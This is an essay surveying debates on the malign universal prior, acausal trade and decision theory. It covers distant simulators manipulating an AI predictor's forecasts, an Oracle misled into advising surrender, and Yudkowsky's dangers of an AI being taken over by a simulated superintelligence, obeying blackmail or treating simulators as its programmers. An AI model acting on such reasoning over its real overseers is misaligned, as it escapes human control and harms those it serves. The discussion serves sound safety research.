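The simulators also can't tell which parts of their universe a program reads out. One critic imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could equally be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Nothing inside the universe depends on these instructions, so its inhabitants can't narrow down the 3^80 possibilities (about 10^38). Christiano replied that they only have to do better than the honest program, which also needs an unlikely output rule to find one particular camera. They could write their message in many places at once, such as in the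 arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter or in collisions of unprecedented energy. He acknowledged that they would never learn whether it had worked.

The critic then tried to count the bits, after some revision:

| What the program must include | Guess |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 bits |
| The output has not started before then | 18 bits |
| The inhabitants write successfully to a channel | 25 bits |
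| They decide to imitate important decision-makers | 15 bits |
| They decide to deceive them | 5 bits |
| Total | 81 bits |

The critic guessed that a program directly favouring data from important decisions, without any simulators, would need only 30 bits, so the honest forecast would outweigh the simulators' forecast by a factor of 2^51, or about 2 × 10^15. Christiano disagreed because he thought a signal the simulators had built to be found would be easier to specify than an important decision-maker. Neither had a way to measure these quantities, and the critic's estimate for the channel alone ranged from 15 to 60 bits.

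### Predicting someone who uses an uncomputable prior

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that the argument confuses the exact prior, which simulators could influence, with whatever a real decision-maker would use. No scientist or AI system can compute the exact prior, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) emphasises, and simulators in a computable universe can neither compute it nor simulate anyone who does. They could calculate a practical substitute and find people who use it, but such a substitute would favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to evolve a whole civilisation before it prints anything useful is extremely slow, so the simulators could not influence the substitute.

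Nostalgebraist also argued that the simulators could never simulate their own influence in time to change it. A decision-maker they can influence must be running the program that generates their universe, along with many others. If they simulate that decision-maker, their simulation contains a copy of them, which runs more slowly than they do because the computer must also simulate irrelevant galaxies and other programs. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the decision-maker reads its message, the simulators are long past that moment and can no longer change what they wrote. Wolpert's self-simulating computer has the same limitation.

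Several people replied that the simulators could use reasoning that takes less computation. One of ten experts advising a government can work out how to influence its decision without cloning the government and the other nine. Similarly, in a contest to find the volume of a pyramid where each player has different measurements, a player who is good at geometry and knows which measurements the others have can tell, without modelling anyone's mind, who will be able to solve the problem. Some chess programs play well even though they treat later moves as random.

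Nostalgebraist granted that an agent might understand the decision-maker's method well enough to steer it without being able to run it, but said that presentations of the argument had not shown this. Leaving a small detail out of an approximation can cause large errors. For example, engineers who ignore the thin layer of air next to a wing get the wing's behaviour badly wrong. Simulations inside simulations might need cruder and cruder approximations, and nobody has worked out whether the errors would stay small.

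Charlie Steiner proposed a way around the lag in 2022. The simulators could stop simulating the other universe just before someone first consults the prior, then write down the data that person is about to enter, followed by an altered continuation. They would not have to simulate the prior. To influence later consultations, they could simulate what follows from each possible answer, which would take one extra bit for each bit of the answer. This works only if the decision-maker has a device that computes the exact prior, and no computable universe contains such a device.

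Steiner set out to show that the prior was not particularly malign, but after making his estimates he decided that it was. He concluded that the first person in a universe to use such a device for a crucial decision would be easy to single out and therefore to manipulate. If everybody used one, the simulators would need about as many bits to specify one user as an honest program would, so they would lose their advantage. Since nobody has such a device, he regards the result mostly as a curiosity.

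Reflective oracles can also make the self-reference consistent, but their answers may be random or not unique. A defender of the argument replied that such answers could still carry a message. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, an oracle that narrows the choice to those two has supplied 99 bits. But nobody in the discussion had a formal model showing that the simulators could choose the message.

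### How long the influence could last

A theorem about prediction errors limits what the simulators can do. Suppose that the true program, including its pointer to the camera, has K bits. The universal prior then gives any sequence of observations at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives it. If we measure surprise at an event of probability q as log₂(1/q), it follows that

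(the predictor's total surprise) − (the true program's total surprise) ≤ K bits.

Suppose K is 300 and each altered forecast gives a probability of only 1/1,000 to something the true program was sure would happen. Each mistake adds about 10 bits of loss, so the predictor can make at most 30 of them in its entire history. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a similar bound holds for a computable method that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

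The bound doesn't determine when the mistakes occur. Simulators could forecast accurately for a century and lie only about the decision they care about, and one lie could be enough if the decision was irreversible. Christiano makes a similar point about decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback. The theorem also assumes that a computable process generates the data, which may not hold if a predictor with the exact prior affects the world it is predicting.

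Wyeth argues that the influence should still fade eventually. A program that predicts interference has to specify when it happens. At most 2^n moments have descriptions of n bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. A predictor that keeps seeing nothing strange after important decisions should gradually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, though this could take many years. Dai suggests that the simulators could slow this down by ending each simulation after they have interfered and using the freed computing power to start a new one from an untouched copy of Predictoria.

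Simulators' threats can stay credible longer than their promises. If the simulators promise a reward and don't deliver it, the predictor learns that it was probably wrong about them. But if it obeys a threat, it never finds out whether they would have carried it out.

### Rival simulators and unsuspecting victims

Different simulators would want different things, so their influences might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe might dominate. Alternatively, if 100 civilisations had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1% and receive about a hundredth of the benefit on average, a loss of only about seven bits for each. But each would have to trust the others to hold back too, which requires the kind of cooperation between distant agents that needs explaining.

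Nostalgebraist also asked who the victims would be. If everyone lives inside some program and uses the prior to work out which one, the simulators face the same danger as the people they deceive. Agents who reason alike would all be better off if nobody interfered, so they could all decide not to interfere. The reply was that some powerful civilisations might trust the prior without considering that someone could manipulate it. A superintelligence that has understood Christiano's argument is a much less promising target, unless its design forces it to act on the forecasts anyway.

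Wyeth lists further conditions. Adversaria must have a simple program, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it. This must happen fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits, though Xu replies that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The inhabitants must also have a lot of computing power and care about universes they can never visit. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, though he no longer thinks the argument contains an obvious logical error.

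Many of these conditions also apply to Alexander's traders, who need to find and simulate each other. But the simulators don't need their victim to model them accurately or agree to anything, as long as programs containing them have a lot of weight in the victim's prior.

### A forecaster that doesn't use the universal prior

Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines humans deciding whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands. They ask an honest superintelligent Oracle how likely their president would be, under each option, to approve of the decision ten years later.

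Ordinary evidence suggests that humans would win the war and be glad they had fought. But the Oracle infers that civilisations elsewhere could simulate an Oracle in this situation with little computation, without simulating everyone else, and that there may be millions of these simulations for every real case. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common in the multiverse than human values. The simulators would therefore probably show it a satisfied president if it recommended surrender and an unhappy one if it recommended war. The Oracle predicts that the president is more likely to approve of surrender, and the humans give up territory because of simulations that may not exist.

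Matolcsi's proposal for sparing humans uses the same uncertainty about being in a simulation, but in his proposal the AI receives a real reward. He gives two reasons why the Oracle's advice goes wrong. First, the humans and the Oracle should have different beliefs, because a farmer who lives near the border has little reason to think anyone would simulate him in detail just to deceive an Oracle. Second, the humans asked for a probability when they should have asked which choice had the best expected results.

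Suppose 99% of Oracles are in small simulations, where their decision affects one planet, and 1% are in real universes, where it affects a billion. If we weight each case by the number of planets affected, the real cases count for 0.01 × 10^9 = 10 million planets and the simulated ones for about one. Someone who cares about the total effect should therefore choose as if the situation were real. This reasoning protects a decision-maker from being swayed by small simulations, but simulators who control a large universe could still offer something worth having.

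Some readers doubted that an Oracle could learn what its simulators want, since the simulation hypothesis is compatible with almost anything. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligence with a lot of computing power could learn at least something about the distribution of their values. He also argued that nearly all simulators would benefit if people handed power to an AI built to discover and carry out the simulators' wishes. So even total ignorance of their individual goals would offer less protection from their influence than it seems to. This argument doesn't show that the Oracle could identify those goals well enough to forecast the outcome of a particular war, which Matolcsi considers a speculative part of the story. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how to build an Oracle that reports its beliefs honestly in this way.

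### Advice not to model distant superintelligences

Yudkowsky wrote *Modeling distant superintelligences* for Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. The page recommends that the first advanced AI should not think about alien civilisations at all unless its makers are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values. It lists four dangers of thinking about them.

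1. The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the simulated mind escapes and takes control.
2. It might come to believe that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it, and that the facts about its world are whatever that superintelligence wants them to be.
3. It might give in to blackmail, for instance if it concludes that a paperclip maximiser will do something terrible unless it secretly adopts the goal of making paperclips.
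4. It might create conscious beings inside its model of an alien civilisation and harm them. Yudkowsky calls this mindcrime.

Yudkowsky would forbid a limited AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, because no known task requires it and its makers would lose little by the ban. He makes an exception for a "Sovereign", an AI that acts fully autonomously. He recognises that the ban would be difficult to enforce, because a capable AI would naturally consider aliens when asking, for example, why humans have never detected any.

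A companion page explains the second danger in more detail and credits the observation to Christiano, with an earlier and less general suggestion by Rolf Nelson. Suppose that an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, and that it defines its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it decides that the most likely cause is a distant superintelligence running a simulation, it will try to do what that superintelligence wants instead. The attack depends on what the AI believes, so the superintelligence doesn't have to run any simulations if the AI is convinced that it would, and it would prefer to save the resources. But an AI that could predict this accurately would know that the simulations didn't exist, so the superintelligence would need some way to make its commitment to running them credible.

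One reader of the Arbital page found the first danger unconvincing. The reader argued that by the time an AI had enough computing power to simulate a hostile superintelligence, it would also be thinking about how to think safely, and its makers would already have had to ensure that it could judge its own robustness. The reader also worried that raising such strange concerns would make people dismiss more serious ones. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of an AI with great intellectual power whose goals stop it from using most of that power. A smaller, hostile mind simulated inside the AI would have no such restraint and might defeat it.

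Telling an AI to ignore the possibility of simulation may not be enough. A participant in the wider debate pointed out that an AI that learns its goals by studying humans could conclude that the humans are "mumans", beings that a distant superintelligence made to look human but gave its own values. Even if the AI then acted as if it were in the real universe, it might pursue the wrong goals. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which hypotheses count as simulation hypotheses, and nobody in the debate knew how to do that.

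## Whether a prediction across universes gives a reason to act

Suppose the prediction succeeds, so a superintelligence knows that a distant agent exists and will do it a favour if that agent predicts one in return. The superintelligence still has to decide whether to return the favour, and the answer depends on its decision theory.

A superintelligence that follows CDT spends nothing on the trade, because nothing it does can affect the other universe. It also has no reason to become an agent that trades with distant agents. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the forecast, because this would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, since its followers would want to stop using it for future problems of this kind. But binding oneself, however early, can't cause anything in another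 universe, so the argument doesn't apply here.

A superintelligence that follows causal decision theory (CDT) could still have other reasons to act on the prediction. If it suspects that it is inside its partner's simulation, its choice may affect the partner. It might also care about distant agents for their own sake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that anyone who wants agents to cooperate should change what those agents care about and keep CDT. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate for ordinary causal reasons. A superintelligence that wanted distant art lovers to get what they wish for could likewise make art as soon as it learned that they existed, without expecting anything in return.

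### When seeing the answer removes the evidence

A follower of EDT can treat her own cooperation as good news about similar agents elsewhere, but only if she hasn't yet found out what they do. Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, shows what happens once she knows. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the player will take just the second box when she sees both full. A player who does see both full can take both for $1,001,000 or just the second for $1,000,000. Under EDT she takes both, as she would under CDT, because she can already see the million and her choice is no longer news about it. The predictor foresees this, so players like her nearly always find the second box empty.

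If she were blindfolded, and the predictor filled the box according to what she would do blindfolded, she would take one box and expect $990,000. With her eyes open she can expect only $11,000, so by her own reckoning a blindfold is worth up to $979,000.

A superintelligence that has simulated its partner is in the same position as the player who can see the money. If the simulation shows the partner cooperating, a superintelligence that follows EDT defects, much as Oesterheld's players did after the postal worker's forecasts. A partner able to predict this would have defected too.

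Such an agent might therefore find out what kinds of agents exist but stop before working out what they will choose. Evidential cooperation requires roughly this much knowledge. Alexander's superintelligences can't stop there if they have already worked out everything that happens in the other universes.

EDT can also lead an agent to pay for good news that her payment doesn't cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a homeowner who hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house is sound, so under EDT she pays. Yet people who pay have termites just as often as people who don't, and differ only in when they get the letter. An agent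 who cooperates because of a correlation with distant agents needs to be sure that the correlation isn't of this kind.

### Dependence without causation

Under FDT, the player who sees two full boxes takes only one. Even though she can see the million, she compares what would happen if her decision procedure responded to two full boxes by taking one or by taking both. If it took one, the predictor would probably have foreseen that and filled the second box, whereas if it took both, the second box would probably be empty.

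Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between an agent's choice and a forecast of it "subjunctive dependence". Two systems have this link when they compute the same function, as two working calculators do when each adds 6288 and 1048. The calculators could be on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Two species might also arrive independently at the same decision theory. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore applies to distant agents. A superintelligence that follows FDT will still cooperate after seeing its partner cooperate, if the partner's choice depended on predicting that it would.

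However, the dependence must involve the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, notes that a predictor could rely on something like nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. Such a predictor doesn't run or model the player's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading of FDT, the player should treat the link as only a correlation and take both boxes. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, replied that there could be a partial link. If a Scottish player takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children, imagining her choosing differently may mean imagining that 10% choosing differently too. That might not be enough to change the prediction.

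Which kind of prediction gives an agent a reason to cooperate depends on her decision theory. A rough forecast of how agents of some type behave can give a follower of EDT a reason, but perhaps not a follower of FDT. An exact simulation can give a follower of FDT a reason, but a follower of EDT no longer has one as soon as she sees the result.

### Paying for an outcome that never happened

Updateless reasoning leads to stranger choices, as counterfactual mugging shows. In the version in *The Hour I First Believed*, God tells someone that He has tossed a coin. On tails, He would have given her $1,000,000, but only if He predicted that she would hand over $5 on heads. The coin came up heads, so He asks for the $5. Paying gains her nothing now. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5), and an updateless agent follows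 the policy that looked best then. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under both CDT and EDT.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presented the original puzzle with stakes of $100 and $10,000. It specified a deterministic coin that lands the same way in almost every branch of the quantum multiverse, so practically no version of the player gets the money. Trade between real universes is easier to accept, because a paperclip maker that gives up a star here can get real paperclips elsewhere. It benefits from them only if it values paperclips outside its own universe.

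A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of the original predictor, a policy of paying is better when

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000,

so when p is below about 0.33. Others replied that once the original predictor has turned up, there is no reason to take No-mega seriously. That is a fair answer to the puzzle, but distant agents never turn up. Some may reward cooperation and others may reward its opposite, so an updateless agent has to know how much weight each kind has, and that depends on the disputed choice of prior.

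Alexander's case for generosity towards the pact's weak members rests on counterfactual mugging. He compares it to a rich person giving to a poor one because their places might have been reversed, but admits that this ignores some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict the rich one. The argument also depends on what the members want. Suppose one member controls 99 galaxies and the other controls one, and each had an even chance of either position. If value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, each member can expect an average of 50 whether or not they share equally. If value rises with the square root of that number, sharing equally raises the average from about 5.5 to 7.1. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values galaxies in proportion to their number, so it gains nothing by being generous unless the weaker party can offer unusually good terms,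 such as God's offer of a million dollars for $5.

### The philosophers' objections

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, finds FDT's advice "insane". In one example, a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save someone from ruin. Under FDT she refuses to pay, because people known to refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz answers that she has already been blackmailed, so she can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

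MacAskill's best-known example is more extreme. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, while Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the prediction was that she would take Right. A note confirms that the predictor expected her to take Right. Under FDT she still takes Left and burns to death. MacAskill thinks that any acceptable theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring chooses the best one.

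Demski answers that an agent disposed to take Left saves $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. He compares complaining about the exception to complaining about a bet at excellent odds after losing it. A member of Alexander's pact could be in a similar position if it joined and then worked out that nobody else would ever do anything for it.

Dai asks what the simulated player saw. If she also saw a bomb, a player who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish player would then take Right, because Right saves her life if she is real, and her choice doesn't matter to her if she is simulated. Dai argues that updateless reasoning can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". He thinks this may be a problem for humans, but not for AIs that people could build without selfish values.

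Defenders of FDT say that its followers end up with more. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so under FDT he has them and is miserable. A participant in the discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result and says that winning agents would have the children.

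MacAskill instead keeps causal decision theory but applies it to characters and rules as well as acts. A cooperative character can then be the right one to have, because other people notice character and respond to it, even if defecting is the right act. This works well among neighbours but doesn't help with distant agents, who don't respond to anything that happens here.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to end the dispute by separating the question of which choice is rational (decision theory) from the question of which choices an agent should bind its future self to make ("commitment theory"). The essay recommends a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and presents this as almost a tautology. Schwarz could accept much of this and still say that the later act is irrational. But applying it to distant agents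 assumes that a commitment made here can do some good in another universe, and a follower of CDT doesn't think it can.

### What a choice determines

All these theories compare what would happen if an agent made different choices. That comparison is hard to interpret in a deterministic universe, where the laws and starting conditions already settle the choice.

Schwarz discusses a problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. A woman who believes in a certain deterministic system of laws must raise or lower her hand. Suppose the enjoyment of raising it is worth 1 to her, and the truth of a certain claim about the past is worth 10. The claim is that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with those laws, entails that she will lower her hand. If she holds the past fixed, as followers of CDT usually do, raising her hand adds 1 whatever the past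 was like. But if the laws are as she believes, everyone who raises a hand in this situation gets 1 and everyone who lowers it gets 10.

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can "control" events they have no causal interaction with, an idea similar to Leslie's quasi-causing. In his main example, two copies of a deterministic program face a prisoner's dilemma with exactly the same inputs. Whatever one writes on a whiteboard, the other writes too, even if it is light-years away. In a comment on Carlsmith, Nesov adds that an agent's policy determines which instances of the agent exist as well as how they act. For example, players who would take both transparent boxes almost never find both full.

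Tegmark's multiverse makes the difficulty worse, because no choice can add or remove a universe. If an agent's program outputs "cooperate", the statement that it outputs "defect" is mathematically false, like a wrong sum. FDT requires the agent to imagine that this statement is true. Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent in Newcomb's problem could equally conclude that the second box would be empty, would be full, or would contain a round square.

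Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This is reassuring for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do, but less so for a superintelligence that can prove what its own code will output. Demski replies that followers of CDT have the same problem, because they should be able to make decisions even if Tegmark is right, and in that case their ordinary suppositions about cause and effect are also suppositions about mathematics.

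MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which systems run the same procedure. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the two machines compute different things. If it means the opposite, they compute the same thing in different notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which meaning the sign has. The worry is greater for minds built on different physics, because an interpreter would have to decide which states in one universe correspond to which in the other. Demski thinks anyone who regards minds as computations needs such facts anyway, for instance to say which systems can suffer.

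### Agents who are predictable but cannot predict

In Alexander's account, mortals are "provisional" members of the pact. They act as the pact requires in their own universe, and in return its members help them elsewhere, perhaps by simulating a person at the moment of death so that she continues in a better world. That reward relies on his suggestion that simulating someone's consciousness can move most of it into the simulation. One reader objected that if an exact copy of a person appeared on the Moon, the person on Earth would not become half as conscious. Members could also reward a mortal by promoting her values in other universes, which doesn't require any theory of consciousness.

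Philosophers have a standard example of a bargain between a party who can predict and one who can't. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she follows either CDT or EDT, she won't pay once she is safe, so the driver nearly always leaves her behind and her expected loss is $990,000. If she would pay, her expected loss is $10,990.

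The hitchhiker doesn't have to predict the driver, because the driver tells her the terms. Newcomb's predictor and the God of counterfactual mugging also explain their rules, and the puzzles stipulate that they are honest. A superintelligence in another universe can't explain its terms to the weaker agent, who has to guess what it wants, what it would give in return, and whether it would keep its word.

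Suppose that helping lowers a mortal's utility by 1, the reward would raise it by 10, and she guesses that she has a probability b of getting it. Even if her decision theory lets her count on such rewards, she should help only if b is above 1/10. If mortals would make the same guess whether or not superintelligences reward help, then a superintelligence gains nothing by rewarding it, and a mortal who realises this should lower b towards zero. Rewarding help makes sense only if a different policy among superintelligences would have led her to a different guess. Her guess might depend on their policy in this way without her simulating anyone, if she has a sound general argument about what such minds do, much as a beginner can predict that a chess master will win without predicting the moves. I don't know of a good enough argument of this kind about distant superintelligences.

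Threats have the same limitation. If punishing uses up resources, a superintelligence gains nothing by punishing agents who would behave the same way regardless. This protects agents who never think about distant threats and agents who would refuse to give in to them. It doesn't protect someone who has convinced herself that a threat exists, because she may obey even if nobody is making it.

### Racing to commit first

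Refusing to give in to threats is a useful commitment, but agents can also commit to being greedy. Suppose two distant agents can share 100 units of benefit, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. One of them commits to demanding 90 without considering the other. If the other predicts this, its best response is to demand 10. But if both commit to demanding 90, both get nothing.

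Being able to predict is a disadvantage here, because the agent that first predicts the other's demands has to adapt to them. Each agent therefore has an incentive to fix its own demands before it has thought about the other, when it knows least about whether those demands are wise. The *Reframing* essay advises people to make the great commitment as soon as possible. Since separate universes share no clock, committing early means settling on a policy at an earlier stage of one's reasoning.

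One defence is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. An agent that considers 50 fair could accept a demand for 90 with a probability of 55%, so that the agent demanding it expects 0.55 × 90 = 49.5, less than the 50 it would have got by asking for 50. The drawback is that both get nothing whenever the demand is refused, even if the other agent sincerely thinks it is fair. If the other agent insists on 60 for that reason, the first still has to refuse at least one time in six to make the demand unprofitable.

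### Armstrong's barriers to trade

Stuart Armstrong expected to find subtle theoretical problems with acausal trade but concluded that most of the obstacles were practical. Agents may be so unusual that it is nearly impossible to work out which ones exist. They may want incompatible things, use incompatible decision procedures, or disagree about fairness. Their makers may also have designed them not to trade.

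The obstacles compound through what Armstrong calls a "double decrease". A smaller trading network has fewer contributors, and each contributes less because each gets less out of it. For example, if each member's contribution is proportional to the number of members, halving the membership cuts the total to a quarter. But there could be so many potential agents that a great deal of trade takes place anyway.

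He also considers a pact among all agents who might have existed, including those who don't exist. It would lead everyone to maximise a single combined utility function, much like Alexander's pact. But an agent who already exists would have to accept terms that may give it nothing, all members would need a common prior, and they would have to decide how much effort to put into excluding logically impossible agents. Alexander says joining is always better from a selfish point of view, but this is true only for agents who judge the pact as if they didn't yet know who they were.

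Armstrong has described how to build an AI that wouldn't trade. A random event determines whether the AI switches on, and its goal counts only the value that exists because it switched on. Distant agents can't observe the event, so they would do the AI the same favours whether or not it switches on, and its goal therefore doesn't count them. The method fails if the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, because the simulators can see the event.

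### Norms in place of deals

In his essay *acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch advises civilisations to ask what is normal in general instead of fixating on one partner. One advantage is that many civilisations would reward the same behaviour at once. Civilisations can also refuse certain kinds of trade, which gives them some influence over the norms.

Critch expects the norms to be fairly ordinary. Many would concern boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home. On a larger scale, a civilisation should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of itself. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this work for a long time. He doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

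Critch uses Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, to show that reasoning about a norm needn't go on forever. Let x mean "everyone follows the norm", and let □x again mean that x has a proof. Suppose we can prove that the agents are built so that x is true whenever "if □x, then x" has a proof.

1. If x has a proof, then so does the weaker statement "if □x, then x".
2. The agents' design then makes x true. This shows that if □x, then x.
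3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof of "if □x, then x".
4. By the agents' design, x is true.

The lemma shows how a norm can support itself, but it applies to any norm, including a cruel one. It therefore can't explain on its own why civilisations would settle on a norm of consent.

Dai asked why civilisations wouldn't just merge their values, as in Alexander's pact. He also noted that most of the participants might be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, which would make their norms harder to guess. Critch answered that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable to partners who have exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. Civilisations would also have to agree on whether to add or multiply their utilities. He thinks they would need norms about boundaries before they could merge safely. This is a good reason to expect some norms, but it doesn't resolve Dai's worry about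 guessing the norms of escaped AIs.

### Deferring to a cosmic host

Bostrom goes further and asks humans to defer to the "cosmic host", by which he means the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways: we may live in a simulation, the universe may be infinite or extremely large, or there may be a multiverse.

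The host could influence places it can't reach, because it controls some regions that outsiders care about and can make what it does there depend on its model of how the outsiders behave. The outsiders then have a prudential reason to do what it wants, if they accept a decision theory that takes this dependence into account. Bostrom also gives moral reasons, which don't require such a decision theory. One is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. Another is that beings who are far better than humans at nearly every kind of reasoning may also know more about right and wrong.

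He also compares humanity to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with people who have all asked to keep the window open. The traveller has a moral reason to respect their wishes, even if he is strong enough to impose his own. Unlike these passengers, the host has not said what it wants.

Bostrom acknowledges that people often don't know what the norms require. The host's members might share values, coordinate by modelling each other, or have conflicting aims. Even if they agree to give everyone a say, they could count votes in very different ways, such as one per civilisation or one per joule of available energy. Without direct communication, humans may have to rely mostly on their own thinking about morality, perhaps helped by imagining how it looks to a disinterested observer, so they risk deferring to a guess about the norms.

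He suspects that a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out the norms and understanding the reasons for them, so the host may want humans to build one that respects the norms. He thinks the host would probably object less to a short, self-limiting delay than to one that made it much more likely that humans would never build superintelligence. This argument assumes that the norms exist and that a superintelligence could discover them, which requires at least the weak version of the claim about distant agents.

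Humans could keep their options open until they know more, but Bostrom warns that the norms may already require something of them. He adds that some prudential reasons for following the norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. For example, a superintelligence that followed EDT could lose its reason to cooperate if it found out what everyone else was going to do.
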